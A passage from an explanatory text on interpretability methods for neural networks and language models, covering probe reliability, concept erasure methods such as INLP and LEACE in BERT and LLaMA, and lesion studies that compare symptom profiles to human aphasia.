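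Testing on new data does not always reveal the problem. It did when Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama examples, and the least-squares error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 in testing. But on the hidden Markov model, the least-squares probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on new sequences, even though it had no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain the results in the table for this model, because those probes were trained on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave open why the near-constant directions are correlated with the property in this model.

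The same weights can create false positives when we ablate an earlier component. Suppose an ablation moves the activations by 0.5 along the direction with s = 0.001. With a weight of 11, the reading changes by more than five standard deviations of the property, even if the model doesn't use that direction. A least-squares probe fitted before the ablation may therefore fail after almost any ablation.

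We can address this by fitting ridge probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one whose direction changes the output most nearly as expected. Too strong a penalty makes the results worse again. This method requires an output for which we know the correct change, and the number units in an object classifier don't have one. In that case, we can at least repeat the downstream test with several penalties and distrust an effect that appears only with the weakest penalty. We can also compare the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions. Jiang does not interpret the ablation of a single direction unless the variance along it is at least three times the variance along random directions.

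The ridge penalty fixes one known fault, but the model may still not use the direction the probe finds. Even the best Llama probe only halved the error. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, so it may not apply to a word-class probe, which predicts categories and usually uses logistic regression.

### Checking the reading against legal moves

In Othello, the legal moves provide a check on a probe for the board. When Chawla and colleagues used a probe to alter the model's representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, as in the original Othello-GPT. Probes trained on one game worked nearly as well for altering the board of the other, so the model seems to represent both boards in much the same way.

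The model's moves also confirmed the role of the components found with the game-identity probe. Chawla and colleagues learned a direction for each component on one set of sequences and used it to steer the model on another set, before any move had revealed which game it was. Without steering, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to ordinary Othello. Steering one way raised this share to 68%, and steering the other way lowered it to 1%. The same procedure with the second-strongest head in layer 5 left the share unchanged.

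Ablating these components raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, about a hundredfold. The ablation would have looked harmless by the most obvious measure, the total probability on legal moves, which only fell from 0.999 to 0.964. When we check a probe result against behaviour, we therefore need to look at outputs that depend on the probed property.

The model's moves can also change while the board probe's readings stay nearly the same. When Chawla and colleagues added the direction for NoMidFlip in layer 5, the model chose more moves that fit that game, but the later readings of the NoMidFlip board barely changed. They conclude that the model keeps track of both boards and that this direction affects which one guides the moves.

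A third game, DelFlank, gave a different result. Trapped discs disappear in this game, and long sequences that are also legal in ordinary Othello are extremely rare. On such sequences, the layer-5 probe for the DelFlank board was 67.1% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ordinary board. Adding the DelFlank direction in layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4% and shifted the model's moves towards DelFlank. The intervention seems to make the model build more of the DelFlank board, which then changes its moves.

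### Four combinations of probe and behaviour

For an ablation, the two measurements can combine in four ways:

| Probe reading | Behaviour | What we can say |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The component affects both the property's encoding and the output. One effect need not cause the other. |
| Changes | Stays the same | The component affects how the property is encoded. We have no evidence that the model uses this. |
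| Stays the same | Changes | The component affects the output, but not through anything this probe reads. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | We have found no role for the component on these inputs. Other components may have made up for its loss. |

If removing a direction that a probe reads also changes the model's behavior, the main alternative explanation is general damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models with separate pathways for interpreting and generating pictures. A probe could read spatial information in the interpretation pathway, but removing the corresponding direction harmed the models' reasoning in general. Removing a direction from the generation pathway mainly harmed performance on text problems that involve space. The comparison with non-spatial problems showed that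 only the second result links a direction to spatial reasoning.

If an intervention changes the model's behaviour but not the probe reading, we should check whether the reading came from a new probe. In Jiang's bracket experiment, the model lost accuracy, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly. The intervention had removed the direction the old probe relied on, so with that probe we would have counted a change in both the behaviour and the reading.

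If only the reading changes, the model may still use the property. One of Jiang's models had to say whether the number of ones was odd. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new linear probe did hardly better than guessing (0.514, with chance at 0.5), but the model solved the task as well as before. It can't have done so without information about whether the number was odd, so that information presumably survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

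Ablating the number units in an object classifier may change only the probe reading. If both an old and a new probe for the number of dogs fail after the ablation, but not after ablating matched controls, we can say that the units carry information about number to the layer the probes read. If the labels and their probabilities stay the same, we have no evidence that the classifier uses this information on those pictures.

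## How can one show that a model uses information it never outputs?

A downstream probe shows which information disappears when we ablate a component. In the removal test, we instead erase one kind of information from the activations, let the model finish its forward pass, and check whether its ordinary output gets worse. If erasing word class makes a language model predict words less accurately, and equally large changes that preserve word class reduce accuracy less, the model was probably using word class.

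*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, points out that this test assumes a probe can read the property and that the property can be removed without damaging anything else. It is easy to check that a probe works but much harder to remove the property cleanly, and most disputes about the test concern the removal.

### Erasing a property one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of activations that it scores as zero, and the method repeatedly moves all activations into such a space:

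1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Remove the part of every activation x that lies along that direction: x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) × w.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

If the property has more than two classes, the classifier has one direction for each class, so every round removes several.

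Here is an example with four words and activations of only two numbers:

| Word | Class | Original activation | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | verb | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| drive | verb | (4, 0) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| bread | noun | (−4, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| road | noun | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The classifier that separates verbs from nouns by the widest margin has weights (1, 1), which give both verbs a score of 4 and both nouns a score of −4. Removing this direction makes "eat" and "road" identical, but a new classifier with weights (1, −1) can still get three of the four words right. Removing that direction too makes all four words identical, so no classifier can separate them.

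It also removes all other information. The weights (−1, 3) originally separated the food words from the travel words, and that distinction is now lost along with word class. If a model then did worse, we couldn't tell which loss caused it.

### Six properties in BERT

*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar and colleagues, applies INLP to BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words. In the main experiment, they left every word visible, so BERT mostly had to reproduce a word it could see, and it was right about 94% of the time. They erased one property at a time from the last layer, where each word has a vector of 768 numbers. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

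The properties included dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), and named entities, which are names of people, places and the like.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal | KL after erasure | KL after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 8.53 | 8.11 |
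| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Word accuracy before any removal was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which come from a different dataset.

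Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it, even though a probe can predict them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the more common class.

The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret. Removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions leaves only 30, and accuracy falls to 12.31% even when the removed directions are random. Accuracy falls further, to 7.05%, when the removed directions are those that encode dependency labels, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the labels.

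Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is closer to what BERT learned to do. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% for random directions. The damage was very uneven:

| Hidden word | Original accuracy | After erasing part of speech | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and") | 78.01% | 4.28% | 72.94% |
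| Determiner ("the") | 82.29% | 16.64% | 83.53% |
| Verb | 46.72% | 34.99% | 44.85% |
| Noun | 42.91% | 34.26% | 38.94% |

This pattern makes sense if BERT uses word class. Knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a few options, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. BERT's errors also fit this explanation. After the erasure, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage would not obviously produce these particular mistakes, so they are better evidence than the overall accuracy that the effect is tied to word class.

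### Giving the label back

If BERT got worse because it lacked the word's class, restoring the class should restore its accuracy. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each vector after the erasure, then retrained the word-prediction step that follows. Accuracy rose to 97.26% for coarse part of speech and 92.68% for fine part of speech, but only to 73.78% for dependency labels. Erasing the dependency labels must have also removed other information that the label could not replace.

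Labels and retraining also improve an intact BERT by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean reaching about 97% or 98%, not the original 94.12%. Among these three, only coarse part of speech reached that level.

Some of the recovery in this control could come from the retraining itself, which can teach the prediction step to work with damaged vectors whatever the extra numbers contain. Repeating the retraining with shuffled labels attached would show how much of the recovery depends on the correct labels.

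### How an unused property can seem important

Random directions control for the amount of information removed, but not for information correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such correlations can produce false positives.

They consider a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender. If the two are correlated in the training data, a gender probe can widen its margin by giving weight to profession, even when gender alone would classify every example correctly. Say the probe's weights are (1, 2). Removing this direction turns the activation (1, 3) into (−0.4, 0.2). The profession number has changed sign, so the classifier now gets the profession wrong, and a researcher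 would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

In experiments on synthetic data and three kinds of text classification, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation between the task and the removed property grew, until the classifier was only guessing. Part of speech is also correlated with other properties, such as a word's position and meaning. The kinds of errors BERT made are evidence that part of speech itself matters, but some of the drop in performance may come from losing these other properties.

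### Gentler ways to erase

INLP removes far more than it has to. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers can predict a property no better, as measured by loss, than a classifier that ignores the activations if, and only if, every class of the property has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class mean, so when the means are equal, the average scores are too.

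Mean projection uses this fact. For each class, it removes the direction that runs from the mean of all the other examples to the mean of that class. In the four-word example, the verbs have mean (3, 1) and the nouns have mean (−3, −1), so the direction to remove is (3, 1). This moves "eat" and "bread" to (−0.4, 1.2), and "drive" and "road" to (0.4, −1.2). One projection removes word class and keeps the difference between food and travel.

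Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that one such projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relations between words less. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, also makes the class means equal, and uses the correlations between the numbers in the activations to do so with the smallest average change.

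Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while the other two removed only one per class, which is 12 for coarse part of speech, 45 for fine and 41 for dependency labels. The table gives BERT's word accuracy when the words are visible, starting from 94.12%:

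| Property | INLP: erased / random | Mean projection: erased / random | LEACE: erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74% / 4.67% | 79.49% / 93.98% | 86.82% / 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.86% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 70.96% / 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% / 90.21% | 86.87% / 94.05% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

The conclusion still holds for these three properties, and the evidence for dependency labels is now much better. With the gentler methods, removing random directions does almost no harm, so the remaining drop is easier to attribute to the property. But with INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. The rerun needed more rounds than the original to erase fine part of speech, and the random control fell from 56.47% to 4.86%.

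The size and order of the effects did change. Erasing coarse part of speech now causes a drop of 4 to 7 points instead of 32. Dependency labels had seemed the most important property, but erasing fine part of speech does more damage under both gentler methods. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking the properties because each erasure removed a different number of directions.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report results from single runs, though they saw similar results when they repeated some of them. They did not test named entities or phrase boundaries because the original data was unavailable, so the finding that BERT can ignore phrase boundaries still depends on INLP.

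The choice of method also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, erasing with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP removed 360 independent directions after 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17, so the peak at layer 6 may have little to do with part of speech.

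LEACE changes a model's activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from passing on what an earlier erasure missed. Belrose and colleagues did this to several LLaMA and Pythia models, which predict the next token. Erasing part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text and Pythia 12B's from 0.62 to 3.20. Erasing random directions raised either model's loss by at most 0.01.

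The Pythia result shows that even LEACE can overstate how much a model uses the erased information. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66 on the same text. A model that had lost only word class should do at least that well. Part of the damage probably comes from later layers, which cannot adapt to the altered activations.

### Is all of it gone, and is anything else damaged?

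Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it preserves other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

The experiment uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must fill the gap with "locks" or "lock". The intervention targets whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and should preserve the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"), which doesn't affect the verb. Separate probes, trained on other data, measure both properties before and after the intervention.

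A perfect erasure should leave the probe for the target undecided, with equal probability on each of the k possible values:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × (distance from equal probabilities)

The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, then 0.4 would have to move to bring it down to 0.5, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the rescaled distance between the other probe's predictions before and after.

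The two pull against each other because properties share directions. Doing nothing is perfectly selective and not at all complete, while setting every activation to zero erases everything. In the four-word example, INLP is incomplete after one round and has destroyed the topic after two. Canby and colleagues found such a trade-off for every method they tested. They combined the two scores into one, reliability, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

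| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches the property to its other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves each activation to the other class instead of removing the difference between the classes. Canby and colleagues suggest that this works much better because the changed activation can correspond to a real input. A sentence about a boy has a counterpart about boys, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an activation with number erased matches no real input. The probes that measure completeness were not trained on such activations, and INLP's low scores may partly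 reflect the probes' errors.

Switching a property also gives a more informative result than erasing it. At most settings, AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.62% to almost zero. If the change had only caused general damage, BERT would have picked between the two forms at random and been right about half the time. Instead, it systematically chose the wrong form, which means that it followed the altered value.

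A high selectivity score covers only the properties that were tested. It is best to test a task that should survive the erasure. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax from a translation model with LEACE, used a probe to check that it was gone, and then tested whether the activations still supported translating single words from English to Japanese, which needs no syntax. Performance on this task fell only slightly, but it was the only property tested.

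*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) extended the scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It also introduced a method that works without a probe, moving an activation in whichever direction raises the logit of "are" above that of "is". This method was more reliable than the earlier ones. However, a test for a hidden function needs to show that the model normally uses the property, and a change in the output can't show this if we chose the intervention to produce that change.

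### From directions to attention heads

These methods remove directions. We can instead remove components to find which ones carry a property. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, did this with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

They first turned five linguistic properties into questions that the model could answer, with the help of a learned prefix. For each property they then searched for the 96 heads that best preserved the answers, and called these essential. With only the other 48 heads, the model named the part of speech correctly 1.9% of the time, compared with 93.21% with the essential ones. Finally, they removed the essential heads and measured the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text:

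| Heads removed | Loss | Increase beyond random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | |
| 96 random heads | 6.94 | |
| Essential for semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 7.04 | 0.10 |
| Essential for phrase types | 7.17 | 0.23 |
| Essential for part of speech | 7.21 | 0.27 |
| Essential for coreference (what "it" refers to) | 7.39 | 0.45 |
| Essential for named entities | 7.64 | 0.70 |

Removing 96 of the 144 heads causes most of the damage whichever heads are chosen, so the test can do little to distinguish the properties. A difference of 0.10 on top of an increase of 3.52 could easily depend on which random heads are drawn. Any two sets of 96 heads also share at least 48.

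As with other constructed outputs, some of the essential heads may only help to produce the answers. The ranking, with named entities at the top, is a reason to investigate those heads further, but it does not show that ordinary prediction depends more on named entities than on part of speech.

### Two readable tags, one that matters

Erasure works best when the experimenter targets a specific place and predicts a specific change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models then had to complete "Box 2 contains the". The only sign that a model has understood the instruction is that it does *not* write "jar".

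Tang and colleagues suspected that the model internally tags the jar as removed. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could read such a tag at the word "jar" and at the box number in the instruction. The researchers erased the probes' directions at each place separately, one layer at a time, in 100 examples that the model had originally got right. They counted an erasure as successful if the model now listed the jar and still listed the other objects in the box, which rules out general damage.

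Erasing the tag at "jar" worked in the early layers, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object. The tag might have survived in another direction, as in Jiang's experiments, but Tang and colleagues also tried to reverse the tag at the box number, and that failed too. For instructions to put an object *into* a box, the corresponding tag did matter at the box number, and to a lesser extent at the object, so interventions at the box number can work.

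If the model uses only the tag on the object, it should treat a removed object as gone from every box. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction with new examples. When the hat was in Box 3 and the instruction was to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag in the failed examples made the models include the hat again in up to 66% of cases for CodeLlama and 59% for Llama. Ordinary test scores had not revealed the flaw because the original boxes never contained two objects of the same kind.

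The erasure changed one particular word in the expected direction, and the explanation correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be.

### What does a null result mean?

If erasing a property doesn't hurt a model's performance, the model may not use the property, or it may have used it before the layer where we erased it. Elazar and colleagues suggest the second explanation for phrase boundaries, which they had erased only after BERT's last layer. When they hid the target words and erased the boundaries from one layer at a time, performance fell most at the middle layers, with phrase starts mattering most at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and phrase ends at layer 6. We should therefore repeat the erasure at every layer before concluding that a model doesn't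 use a property.

Later layers can also rebuild what we erased. When the words were visible, erasing coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found the same after using LEACE to erase a measure of how extended an object is in the sky. Within one attention layer, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before. Erasing the property again at each later layer, as Belrose and colleagues did, addresses this.

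The property may remain in a form that linear methods cannot remove. Suppose verbs have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every verb and −1 for every noun. A later MLP layer could compute this product. Real activations contain such information too. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier was right 49.3% of the time and a small nonlinear network 85.0%.

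Incomplete erasure can even reverse the conclusion about whether a model uses the information. Jiang removed a probe's single direction from a pretrained Mamba model, a language model that doesn't rely on attention, while it judged whether a string contained an odd number of ones. Accuracy fell by 0.02%. When Jiang used INLP to remove every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer, the model lost almost all of its accuracy. The study's two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy under this full erasure, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

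A claim that a model doesn't use some information is most convincing when the same test detects use elsewhere. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares sequence models before and after fine-tuning, focusing on information that has no bearing on the next token. After fine-tuning on examples, about half of this information was still readable, but one model's use of it had dropped to 1% of the original level. The test had detected use before fine-tuning, so the low result afterwards is evidence that use fell.

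The evidence on BERT's phrase boundaries supports only the claim that, when the words are visible, the final prediction step does not need the boundaries in the linear form that a probe reads. When the words were hidden, erasing phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.27%, so BERT may make some use of phrase ends even in that layer.

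## What can a battery of behavioural tests show?

The removal test needs a property that researchers can name and label in advance, such as word class. With a behavioural battery, we can start without such a property, ablate a component, and infer its function from which test scores fall and which don't.

Neuropsychologists have reasoned this way about brain damage since the nineteenth century. In 1861, Paul Broca described a patient who could hardly speak after damage to one area of the left frontal lobe, but still understood most of what others said. This profile suggested that the area helps produce speech but is not needed for language in general.

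### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage to one component lowers the score on one test much more than on another. In a double dissociation, damage to a second component has the opposite pattern. Here is an invented example:

| | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 98% | 90% |
| Component A ablated | 70% | 86% |
| Component B ablated | 89% | 56% |

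If we had ablated only B, we could not conclude that B is an arithmetic component. Arithmetic falls by 34 points and grammar by 9, but this difference could arise because the arithmetic test is harder. Suppose a grammar question takes one step, an arithmetic question takes five, and the intact model gets each step right 98% of the time. It would then score 98% on grammar and 0.98⁵ = 90% on arithmetic. If ablating B reduced the success rate for every kind of step to 89%, grammar would fall to 89% and arithmetic to 0.89⁵ = 56%, which are the same drops of 9 and 34 points.

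The results for A don't fit this explanation. A grammar score of 70% would imply an arithmetic score of 0.70⁵ = 17%, but the model still gets 86%. More generally, suppose both tests depend on a single resource, and losing more of it never raises a score. Then the ablation that destroys more of the resource must leave both scores at least as low as the other ablation does. In the table, the grammar score is lower after ablating A and the arithmetic score is lower after ablating B, so the two ablations must differ in more than severity. This argument only compares scores on the same test, so it holds even though one test is harder than the other.

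A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules for grammar and arithmetic. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice found that graded damage to a small network could produce a double dissociation without separate modules, as Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*.

### Two kinds of grammar

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for a double dissociation in six language models. Human languages are hierarchical, meaning words form phrases and phrases form sentences. The researchers compared ordinary sentences with ones that follow a counting rule, such as "a woman reads a doesn't chapter", where "doesn't" must be the fifth word. After seeing ten labelled examples, each model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether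 a new sentence followed the rule.

The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Here a neuron is one number in the output of an attention or MLP layer. They collected the top 1% for each hierarchical grammar into one set and did the same for the counting grammars. They then cut the second set to the size of the first in every layer and mean-ablated each set.

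Ablating the hierarchical set lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than ablating the counting set did, and the reverse held for counting grammars. Ablating the same number of random neurons in each layer lowered accuracy less than ablating either set. Both tests use the same "Yes" and "No" answers, so neurons that just help produce those answers can't explain why each set mattered more for its own type of grammar.

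The models were trained on far more ordinary sentences than sentences with "doesn't" in fifth place, so the hierarchical neurons might respond to familiar text instead of hierarchy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore replaced all the words with made-up ones. Ablating the hierarchical neurons found with English sentences still impaired the models more on the hierarchical versions of these nonsense sentences than on the counting versions.

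The double dissociation appeared in Mistral 7B, both Llama 3.1 models and the larger Qwen 2 model, but not in Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen 2. It held for English and Italian, but only sometimes for Japanese. Every test was a judgement about grammar, so the neurons may contribute equally to tasks the researchers didn't test, such as following an argument. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how selective the neurons are outside these judgements.

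### A profile for each weight matrix

Roll and colleagues used a much broader battery, adapted from clinical tests for aphasia, the loss of language abilities through brain damage. The model answers 20 prompts, with tasks such as describing a childhood memory, repeating the word "catastrophe", naming an animal with a mane, and saying whether you cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each answer for 21 symptoms, including missing function words, invented words, repetition and drifting off topic.

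The researchers tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. Each layer has seven weight matrices. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The MLP (also called a feed-forward network) has gate, up and down matrices. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Replacing the weights with their average instead gave broadly similar results. The tests covered 2,528 lesions and 112,426 scored outputs.

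At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The average number of symptoms per output was 1.445 and 1.350. To compare the profiles as well as the totals, Roll and colleagues computed

profile distance = square root of the sum over symptoms of (rate after MLP lesions − rate after attention lesions)²

The distance was 3.73 percentage points (confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and rose to 8.05 for lesions that removed a whole matrix. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, separating the MLP matrices from the attention matrices gave the largest distance. The median for the other divisions was 1.16. The difference between the two kinds of layer is therefore unlikely to be an accident of how the researchers grouped the matrices.

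But it is not a double dissociation. Answers with unclear meaning were 2.72 points more common after MLP lesions, which accounts for more than half of the squared distance (7.4 of 13.9). The eight largest differences listed in the paper are all symptoms that were more common after MLP lesions, and they account for so much of the distance that no other symptom can differ by more than about 0.7 points. Roll and colleagues describe attention lesions as doing more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. But false starts, a fluency symptom, were 0.98 points more common after MLP lesions, and symptoms involving word sounds appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs.

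MLP lesions might therefore just do more damage. To control for this, the researchers subtracted each lesion's average symptom rate from its profile, which left a distance of 3.21. General damage could still account for some of that distance, because it may raise some symptoms more than others, just as it lowers scores more on a harder test.

A better control compares MLP and attention lesions with nearly equal KL divergence. In 96 such pairs from two of the models, the median profile distance was 28.3 points. This is much larger than 3.73, partly because each pair compares two single lesions, scored on 20 prompts each, instead of averages over hundreds. Two attention lesions with equal KL might be almost as far apart.

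Another of the paper's checks suggests that much of this distance is noise. In Gemma, with 75% of the weights removed and ten symptoms scored, the profiles of key-matrix and MLP lesions were 17.3 points apart on average. Removing a different random 75% of the weights from the same matrix changed its profile by 13.5 points. So it is hard to tell from one lesion's profile what kind of matrix was damaged. A classifier trained on four of the models identified the type of lesion in the fifth with 55.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

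### Symptoms that were there before the lesion

A symptom that appears after a lesion may not have been caused by it. On the open-ended prompts, repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic occurred at an average rate of 33.4% in the lesioned models and 32.3% in the intact ones. For the symptoms involving meaning, the rates were 4.3% and 4.4%. Small models that always choose the most likely next token often get stuck in loops, and many of the lesions were mild or in layers where they had little effect.

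The comparison between MLP and attention lesions still holds despite this, because it pairs lesions in the same model and the intact rate cancels out. But we can't tell much about what a lesion does from a headline figure such as 59.4% unless the intact model's rate appears beside it.

Severe lesions had more obvious effects. With the key matrix of layer 12 removed, Gemma described a scene by repeating "The boy is pushing the girl". With the gate matrix of layer 1 removed, it answered a question with "The following, the, the, the". With the gate matrix of layer 15 damaged, it called a cutting tool a "kneec".

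### Early and late layers

The effect of a lesion also depended on its depth. Missing function words and word endings were most common after lesions in the first layers, and several symptoms involving meaning peaked with lesions in the first half of the network. False starts and misformed words peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers may do most of the processing of grammar and meaning, while later ones turn the result into text.

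Severity could also explain this pattern. Every later layer receives the effects of an early lesion, so early lesions may cause unintelligible text and later ones only an occasional odd word. Comparing early and late lesions with equal KL would help separate the two explanations. The late peaks also depend on little data, because the symptoms involving word sounds account for only a few hundred positive scores and the researchers scaled each symptom to its own maximum.

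Lesions had less effect on larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Lesions in several layers at once produced symptoms that again differed by component. When the researchers removed 25% of the gate weights in these layers, 41% of outputs contained repetition, compared with 2% for the key weights.

The null result at 7 billion parameters doesn't show that single layers do nothing, because other layers may compensate or the prompts may be too easy to reveal a mild deficit. A more demanding test detected large deficits in a 3-billion-parameter model. The model had to choose between closely matched sentences, and damaging the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered its accuracy by 52.5 points on grammar and 30 points on meaning.

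### Many tests and an imperfect judge

The more tests a battery contains, the more likely one of them is to show an effect by chance. If we test 21 symptoms separately at the usual 5% level, and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. Testing each symptom for each of seven matrices would give about seven false positives on average.

Roll and colleagues corrected for making 21 comparisons between MLP and attention lesions. The differences in unclear meaning and false starts remained significant, but the difference in drifting off topic did not, even though it was 1.36 points. Their main result needs no such correction because it comes from a single test of the distance between whole profiles.

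The automatic judge adds errors of its own. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On unclear meaning, the symptom that contributes most to the profile distance, kappa between the judge and human experts was 0.467. When a second language model, Gemma 4, rescored some of the outputs, its kappa with Gemini on this symptom was only 0.069.

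When the profiles included only the 11 symptoms with the best agreement, which left out "unclear meaning", the distance between them fell from 3.73 to 1.54 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). The two kinds of lesion also differed on simple counts that need no judge, such as the share of repeated words and how much of the prompt's content the answer mentioned. We can therefore be fairly confident that MLP and attention lesions have different effects on average, but much less confident about which symptoms differ.

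### Can damage to a language model reproduce aphasia?

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that damaging selected components reproduces two clinical types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

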